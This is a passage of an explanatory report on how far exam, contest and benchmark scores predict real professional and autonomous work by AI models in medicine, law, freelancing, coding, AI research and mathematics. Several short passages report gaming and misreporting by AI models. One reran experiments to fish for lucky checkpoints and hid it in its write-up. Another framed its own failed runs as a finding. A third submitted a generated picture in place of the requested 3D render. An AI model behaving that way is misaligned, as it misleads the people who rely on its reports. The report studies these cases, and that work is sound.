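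Claims about ability outside the test need still more evidence, because even a reliable skill may not extend beyond one game or one kind of problem. People should also supervise a model differently from an employee with the same score. A manager whose new employee gets 80% of cases right can usually concentrate on the difficult ones, where most of the mistakes will be. With a model that scores 80%, the manager should also check a random sample of the easy cases until there is evidence of where its mistakes fall.

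## From exam scores to professional practice

Even among people, exam scores predict only a small part of how well someone later does the job, and a model passes a licensing exam without the training that human candidates share. People still often conclude that a model that passes could do some of the work of a doctor or lawyer, which is roughly what passing is supposed to mean for a human candidate.

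### Exam scores and patient deaths

The best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record who treated each patient and who died. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania for one of five common serious conditions, such as pneumonia or stroke. The USMLE is the three-part exam that doctors must pass to practise in the US. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. About 2.7% of the patients died, so this is a difference of one to two deaths per thousand patients.

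The effect is small partly because one doctor has limited influence. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, and differences between hospitals for about 12%. The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the exam's data and has an interest in showing that the exam works.

Other tests show a similar pattern. *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, from the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam, describes a study of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training showed no clear relation to deaths. In the UK, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted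 by poor performance* links low marks in postgraduate exams to later professional sanctions.

Exam scores are worse at predicting how supervisors rate doctors. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that, for family doctors, the first two parts of the USMLE predicted later exam scores but not supervisors' ratings. This may not be a serious failing of the exams, because the ratings did not predict patient deaths and so may not be a good measure of medical skill.

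### Bar exam scores and lawyers' ratings

Lawyers have no equivalent of a death rate, so researchers have to rely on ratings. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, the first study to compare bar exam scores with new lawyers' effectiveness, used evaluations by supervisors, peers, judges and the lawyers themselves. It covered 524 recently licensed lawyers in Nevada, according to UC Law SF (2025). In Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), two people involved in the project describe the relation between multiple-choice scores and rated effectiveness as "negligible, although positive". Judges' ratings correlated modestly with scores on the written parts of the exam.

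The weak result has at least two possible explanations besides a poor exam. Ratings may be as unreliable in law as they seem to be in medicine. The study also included only people who had passed, so it left out the candidates who might have shown the exam's value most clearly. If scores correlated 0.30 with later performance among all first-time takers, excluding the 31% who score below the most common passing mark would reduce the correlation to about 0.21.

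### Skills that exams leave untested

Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate with an opponent. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts and make clear what needs an answer. A practising lawyer may have to work these out, because a client may not know which facts matter.

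An exam can leave these skills out and still be useful if candidates learn them elsewhere. American doctors also need a medical degree and supervised hospital training, so the exam only has to check their knowledge. New lawyers usually have less supervised experience, which is one reason a Nevada commission proposed combining a knowledge exam with a practical test and supervised practice. Several other states are considering alternatives to the bar exam, according to *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (Washington State Bar News, 2026).

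A model's score comes without these other assurances. The doctors in the Pennsylvania study could all examine a patient, notice that someone was getting worse, and lose their licence for negligence. The 6% figure describes the effect of extra knowledge in people who already had those abilities and responsibilities, so it doesn't show what the same knowledge achieves without them. We therefore can't use it to predict that a model three standard deviations above the average doctor would lower the odds of death by 17% (0.94³ ≈ 0.83).

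### Members of the public with a chatbot

A randomised study from the University of Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens when the person asking has no medical training. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name a possible cause and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

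The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full descriptions. People using the same models did so at most 34.5% of the time, compared with 47% for the control group. The models alone chose the right action in 56% of cases. Their users did so in at most 44%, no better than the control group.

In the conversations, some participants left out important symptoms, so the model had less information than when it received the full description. GPT-4o still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, which means many participants saw a right answer and did not adopt it. Each problem accounts for roughly half of the drop from 95%.

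A model can reduce the first problem by asking more questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose. A list of possible diagnoses counted as correct if one of the top five matched what a clinician had told the user. By this measure, the four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions and those the model chose.

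The researchers also gave 517 of the conversations to doctors, who wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. When only one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis, it was the chatbot's about 72% of the time. The chatbot's advantage came from conversations in which the doctors were unsure of their answers. In a clinic, those doctors could have asked another question or examined the patient, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot would outperform them there. It also doesn't show whether users would have believed the right diagnosis, because the study scored the chatbot's list and not the user's conclusion.

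Another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared a plain chatbot with a version that led people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. In a survey afterwards, 74% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plain one. Doctors who did not know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 51% of the plain ones. Both versions used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their instructions, so an exam score for the model could not have predicted the difference. Users' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, which is a reason to collect both.

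### AI in working clinics

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors'. They rated the treatment plans similarly for safety, but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

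This is much stronger evidence than an exam score, though the conditions were favourable. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, the study excluded mental health problems, and a doctor watched every chat, though none had to step in. The patients' own doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced their diagnoses and made AMIE and the doctors look more alike.

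The largest studies come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, used a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to check what the officer typed and showed a red alert for serious problems. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records judged that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When the clinics phoned patients later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

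A randomised trial at the same chain then used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again found that officers with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans.

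The trial rules out a large benefit over two weeks but not a modest one. Treatment seldom failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement. The study of USMLE scores needed about 150,000 patients to detect a 6% difference in the odds of death, and a trial of fewer than 10,000 could easily miss an effect of that size. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general problem that the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, have many causes, while those easiest to attribute to the AI may matter less.

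### Legal research and drafting

GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, but it was unreliable at legal research. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and three commercial research tools on 202 questions. More than 40% of GPT-4's answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. For the commercial tools, which search a legal database before answering, the rate was between 17% and 33%. Some questions were deliberately difficult, such as those that assumed something false about the law, so everyday error rates were probably lower. Still, GPT-4's bar exam result was little guide to this weakness, because the exam doesn't require candidates to find and cite cases.

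Later systems did better. In October 2025, Vals AI reported a test of about 200 legal research questions in which four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. One of the four was ChatGPT with web search, so a general model with a search tool could by then match lawyers on self-contained research questions. The test did not cover deciding which question to ask, which often requires interviewing the client.

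For drafting and analysis, the best evidence comes from people working with AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had 127 law students complete six realistic assignments, such as writing a persuasive letter. The students did some with no AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview, and some with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Both tools made the students much more productive and improved the quality of most assignments. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more invented material, while those using Vincent AI invented about as little as students working without AI.

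### Skills, information and the exchange with the user

A model that does well on an exam can do badly in practice because it lacks a skill, because it lacks information or tools, or because communication with the user breaks down. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. If the model fails even with the full case and the right tools, it probably lacks a skill. If adding a search engine or test results fixes the problem, the model lacked information or tools. If it succeeds with a written case but fails when a user describes the same case, the problem is in the communication.

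The Oxford study found two of these causes. Its models chose the right action in only 56% of cases even with the full description, so they were poor at judging urgency. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so their users' much lower rate came mostly from the conversation between user and model.

Missing information is harder to notice, because test cases are often too complete. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two tools for judging how urgently a patient needs care, using cases based on doctors' notes. Such notes may already reflect the doctor's interpretation, so they can be more informative than what a patient would say. But the tools had no access to the patients or their vital signs, while the nurses whose judgements served as the standard had seen both. AMIE's less practical treatment plans might also reflect missing information about what was easy to arrange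 at that clinic, or weaker judgement.

Newer models have made many findings about skill out of date. The Oxford models and GPT-4o, which Penda used, are now old, and their error rates should not be taken as those of current systems. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Legal research results also improved quickly, though because of both better search tools and better models.

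Findings about how models interact with users are likely to hold for longer. The Oxford models could already name the condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could have added at most five percentage points. Better questions and clearer advice could have added far more, and newer models may well provide them. But Breda and colleagues and Tan and colleagues improved results by changing the instructions, not the model. A stronger model would still miss some symptoms if it waited for the user to volunteer them all.

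Trained users can also ignore good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. A better model would not help much with this problem unless it also led officers to act on its correct warnings.

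### Testing people and AI together

Because so much depends on the user, some researchers want to score the person and the AI as a team. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the usual comparison between a model and unaided people encourages developers to build replacements for workers and gives little credit for asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They cite earlier work showing that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse if people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

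A proposed first test would give programmers real problems from open-source software. Some would work alone and others with an AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also attempt the problems by itself. Researchers would measure the quality of the work, how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and whether their unaided skills improved or declined.

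Such tests are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest that developers first test the model alone, then with simulated users, and finally with real people before release. The Oxford study shows why simulated users cannot replace real people. When another AI model played the patient, it identified a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have missed much of the problem.

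A team's score also depends on who the people are, just as a percentile depends on the comparison group. The improvements in Nairobi were among clinical officers using GPT-4o at one chain of clinics, but experienced specialists might gain less from the same tool. Researchers therefore need to report the users' training and their experience with AI, and repeat the test when the users or the model changes substantially.

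Team results are weak evidence of how an AI system would perform with nobody checking it. A doctor may catch a wrong dose that the AI suggests, so the team can have a good safety record even if the AI would be dangerous alone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a self-driving car, for example, needs thorough testing by itself. A team can also do worse than the AI alone, as people using the models did in the Oxford study. The team score then understates what the AI could do if it received complete information and someone acted on its answer.

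## From contest results to autonomous work

In September 2025 OpenAI's system beat every human team at the finals of the ICPC, the programming contest for university teams. The next month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best AI agent tested completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard.

OpenAI's ICPC entry combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, while the best agent on the freelance projects was Manus, another company's commercial product. But GPT-5 also attempted the freelance projects and completed only 1.7% of them, so the difference in systems probably explains little of the contrast in results.

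### What a contest leaves out

A contest problem specifies exactly what a correct program must do, and a computer can check an answer within seconds. Contestants start with an empty file, finish within hours, and never have to find out what a client wants. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company to accompany a recorded voiceover the client supplied. No set of test cases can determine whether either result is good enough.

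Automatic checking also let o1-ioi turn 10,000 submissions per problem into a gold-medal score at the IOI. A freelancer hired to make a ring could not send the client 10,000 versions and expect to be paid.

Existing files and code add unwritten requirements. A new function has to follow the conventions of the surrounding program, and a customer record may be wrong. A few tests include such problems on purpose. For example, AutomationBench sets 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications and plants misleading records in them, according to *ShellBench* (2026).

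Test designers have to trade control against realism. *Work Agents* (2026) notes that tasks written by experts specify their requirements most precisely, while tasks built from real workspaces are closer to what happens when someone delegates a job. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that agent tests concentrate on skills such as getting information and working with computers, and neglect interacting with other people. The tests also cover little management or legal work, though people do much of that work on computers.

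### The Remote Labor Index

The index contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video, data analysis and product design. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each freelancer supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

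An agent receives the brief and the files. Human graders then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main result, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

This human-relative score compares AI work with the work of one professional per project. Mazeika and colleagues also put it on an Elo scale where the freelancers' work is rated 1,000. An automation rate of 50% would match that rating, and 2.5% corresponds to about 364. A second freelancer given the same brief would not match the first every time, so a rate of 100% is well above the human level. The freelancers also chose which past projects to offer the researchers, and probably offered some of their better work.

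The graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but because nearly all the work failed, they could have agreed about that often by chance. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Even these projects leave out part of a freelancer's job. The researchers excluded work that required talking to people, because every agent had to work from the same written brief. They also excluded back-end development, where programming contest skills might have helped, because graders could not easily assess it on a web page.

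The best automation rate has risen quickly since the first results.

| Published | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models are only part of the reason. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, each model had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects,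 it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5.2's result by about six percentage points either way, far less than its lead over those two models. Its 41.3% corresponds to an Elo rating of about 939, only 61 points below the freelancers.

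The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time the freelancer had needed went up, even though a longer project offers more chances to make a mistake. Within this set of projects, the kind of work mattered more than its length. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that take people hours, but they still couldn't do some tasks that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game.

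### Why tests of professional work disagree

OpenAI's test of professional tasks, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gave a very different picture from the first freelance results, which came out in the same month. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were already approaching the quality of the professionals' work.

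By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, according to Epoch AI. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of projects.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports even lower scores than the Remote Labor Index. More than 250 industry experts helped build its more than 1,000 tasks, which cover non-physical work in 55 fields and have verifiable outcomes. In June 2026, agents fully passed an average of less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest group. This figure excludes the easier tasks and averages over many combinations of model and harness, so the best combination may have done better.

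Different standards for success could produce much of the disagreement. Suppose a report has 20 requirements, and a model and an expert each have a 95% chance of meeting any one of them. Experts comparing the two reports would prefer the model's about half the time, which is parity. But if a pass requires meeting all 20, the model and the expert would each pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 50 requirements, each would pass about 8%. A low pass rate on a strict test therefore shows a gap between models and people only if people have taken the test too.

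The kind of work also differs. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, whereas their own projects include a lot of design, audio and video. A model that writes as well as a consultant may still be unable to animate an advertisement.

Test designers disagree about which work should count. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, or from a government list of occupations, as *Agents' Last Exam* does. They expect AI to have its largest effects in a few difficult fields, so their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. In late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. Safety filters that block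 some biology and cybersecurity tasks lowered both scores. GDPx's fields are suitable for comparing the strongest models, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how much of all office work AI can do.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch AI employees' own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

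*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch had earlier dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps a test difficult, but the results then understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

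GDPval's critics at Epoch AI point out that AI's economic effects remained muted after models had matched the experts on the test. This could mean that the test omits something important about the work, or that companies were slow to change how they operate. In the second case, a perfect test of ability would have been just as bad at forecasting economic effects.

### Code that passes its tests

Software engineering lies between contests and freelance work because programmers work on existing code, but tests can check part of the result. SWE-Bench, a popular benchmark, uses problems from real open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. The best score had reached 93.9% by May 2026. METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, has studied whether the people who run such projects would accept the code.

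In August 2025 METR reported on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR judged that none of its solutions could have gone into the project unchanged. They lacked documentation or tests of their own, or the code was hard to maintain. Fixing a solution that passed would have taken a person about 26 minutes on average.

In a larger METR study in March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-Bench projects reviewed nearly 300 AI-written solutions. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the original human solutions. The AI solutions came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer models may write more acceptable code.

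Newer results still show a large gap between passing tests and writing good code. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI, counts basic solutions separately from "tasteful" ones, which must also meet standards of code quality and design. The table combines results from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) with the same models' automation rates on the Remote Labor Index.

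| Model | Basic solutions | Tasteful solutions | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

GPT-5.5 produced more basic solutions than the other two models but fewer tasteful ones. About 28% of its basic solutions were also tasteful, compared with 63% for each of the others. The three models rank in the same order on tasteful solutions as on the Remote Labor Index. This match is only suggestive, because three models would rank the same way by chance one time in six and Fable 5 had a larger budget on the index. But it is what we would expect if satisfying a demanding reader of code and satisfying a client require some of the same abilities.

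### Developers who work with AI

METR has also measured how AI affects programmers' speed. In its first study, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

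This result is hard to reconcile with the test scores of the time, but the two measure different things. The developers knew their projects well, so they had little need for an assistant that could navigate unfamiliar code. They also had to read and correct what it wrote. The same tools might have saved time for a less experienced programmer on a new project.

In February 2026, METR estimated from its next experiment that developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Some developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others had held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, so the true saving was probably larger.

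By November 2026, METR was investigating how much AI was speeding up research across a whole company, Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

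A twofold speed-up doesn't mean that AI was doing half of the research alone. A researcher who hands all the programming to AI but still chooses the experiments could work much faster, even if the AI would make no progress by itself.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested the whole research process in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method for improving a language model after its main training, and asked each to invent a better one without internet access. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

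Neither model came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out gains that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which lets a useless method get a good score by luck. Fable 5's notes described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone who used such an agent for research would have to check all of its work.

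Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without naming it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty, along with having one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. SDPO is known because it worked, and researchers elsewhere presumably spent similar amounts of computing time on ideas that failed. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours, and some of them might also end up with nothing.

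Another study used research that nobody outside the team had seen, which avoids choosing a known success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. Two papers are a small sample, but Epoch's test also found that the agents were much better at running experiments than at judging the value of the results.

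### From olympiads to research mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that contest results can be an early sign of more valuable abilities. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025 and scored full marks a year later. In autumn 2026, they began to prove major results that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

One of these concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Putting the theory on a rigorous footing is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions published in 2000. OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof of this half in Lean. The written version is 1,147 pages long. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI then affirmed the Lean version. People still need to check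 that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a computer can confirm only that the proof is valid. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, in 30 hours. The theorem had already been proved, so this result shows skill at long, exact work more than at discovery.

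Contest results predicted autonomous work better in mathematics than in programming. AI did important mathematics soon after winning the gold medals in 2025. But more than a year after the ICPC result, the best model still failed on most of the freelance projects, and agents could not invent a training method.

Research mathematics, like a contest and unlike most jobs, has exactly stated problems and a reliable way to check answers. A system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem, and Lean will reject every wrong proof. Epoch's research task also had a numerical score, but the score varied by chance, so the agents could raise it without improving their method. If contest skills carry over to autonomous work because results can be checked reliably, they should next carry over to fields where a computer can distinguish a good result from a lucky one. One success in mathematics is not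 enough to establish this, and better models might have produced the proofs even if no AI system had ever entered an olympiad.

### Why scores rise together

A broader argument for using contest results to predict autonomous work is that models that improve on one test usually improve on others. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, calls SWE-Bench a reliable proxy for general coding ability. As evidence, he says that most people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now write code entirely through AI. These people are far from typical programmers, but many could easily write the code themselves, so their choice is some evidence of the AI code's quality.

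The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 40 benchmarks into a single score, which makes sense only if results on the benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Models have also improved at tasks that few companies can have targeted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

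But correlations across models can be very high even when we can't learn anything useful about one test from another. Almost everything about AI has improved with time, so any two scores that rise from year to year will be correlated. The table shows six imaginary models.

| Year | Model | Contest score | Job score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 20 | 12 |
| 2024 | B | 24 | 8 |
| 2025 | C | 50 | 42 |
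| 2025 | D | 54 | 38 |
| 2026 | E | 80 | 72 |
| 2026 | F | 84 | 68 |

The correlation between the two scores across all six models is 0.99, but in every year the model with the better contest score is worse at the job. An employer who chose between E and F by their contest scores would pick the wrong one.

Researchers can remove the effect of time by comparing only models released within a few months of each other, or by subtracting each period's average from both scores before calculating the correlation. The result would show whether a contest score helps in choosing among the models available on a given day. But leading models released around the same time have similar scores, and a narrow range lowers a correlation, just as leaving out failed candidates does in studies of the bar exam. Adding smaller models from the same months would widen the range, though much of the correlation might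 then reflect model size.

Same-date comparisons show that leading models differ in ways an overall score doesn't show. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164. Astra's score is a record 170 when calculated from mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 when calculated from software engineering benchmarks alone, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan and colleagues found the same pattern a few weeks later in Astra's successor, which led their test overall but did badly at software engineering. Two-point gaps in the overall index deserve little weight, since Mantell and Stewart list Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164.

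### Which model, when, and how much of the work

People use scores to predict which of two models will do a job better, when models will be able to do it, and how much of it they can do alone. A score can be good evidence for one of these predictions and almost no evidence for another.

This evidence is most useful for ranking models, provided that the test resembles the job and the gap between the models is large. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human graders of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although the brief called for a picture of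 its 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice. A company could have used the AI judge's scores to choose between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but they would have badly misled it about how much work to hand over.

Rankings become less reliable as the test becomes less like the job. Ranking models by basic solutions on Senior SWE-Bench would have put GPT-5.5 ahead of both Claude models, the reverse of the order on freelance work. Contests are even less like the job, because every problem has an exact answer and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards.

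Predicting when AI will acquire a skill requires a trend, which a single contest result can't show. The prediction also depends on the shape of the curve used to extend the trend. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. In July 2026, a straight line would have given a forecast of about 22% for November, growth by a constant factor would have given about 40%, and an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100% would have given about 34%. The actual figure was 41.3%. Growth by a constant factor came closest, but it can't continue for long because it would take the rate past 100% by March 2027.

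Such forecasts also assume that progress continues at its earlier pace and that test conditions stay the same. Neither assumption held here. The agents got better tools and larger budgets between the first results and July, and Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed after October 2025, if METR is right. A forecast based on earlier years would have predicted slower progress than this. Contest results can still give early warning because they often show a large improvement before the same models do well at anything else. In mathematics the warning came a little over a year ahead, but no comparable lag has emerged for freelance work, where models have improved steeply but still fail more often than they succeed.

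Contest scores provide almost no evidence about the share of work that AI can do alone, and even tests of real work produce very different results. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, scored 16.4% on GDPx, and fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. These results are compatible because each depends on which tasks the designers chose and how strictly they graded.

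The share of projects an agent completes is also different from the share of their total value it earns. Half of the projects on the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less. An agent that completed exactly those would have an automation rate of 50% but would earn at most $24,000 of the roughly $144,000 total, or about 17%.

Agents can be useful well before they can work unaided. Suppose a project takes a person 11.5 hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one hour. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch, using the agent saves time once it succeeds on more than about 9% of projects. At a 2.5% success rate, the person loses about 43 minutes per project on average. At 41.3%, the person saves about 3.7 hours. But the person has to check every project, because nobody knows in advance which ones the agent will complete. Some failures, like the bathroom picture, look fine until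 someone opens the file.

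## Scales that keep the human anchor but change the unit

Because a rank depends on who entered the contest, some researchers want to keep people as the reference but use a more stable unit. One proposal uses the share of humanity that could do a task, and another uses the time a skilled person would need.

### Levels for the world's population

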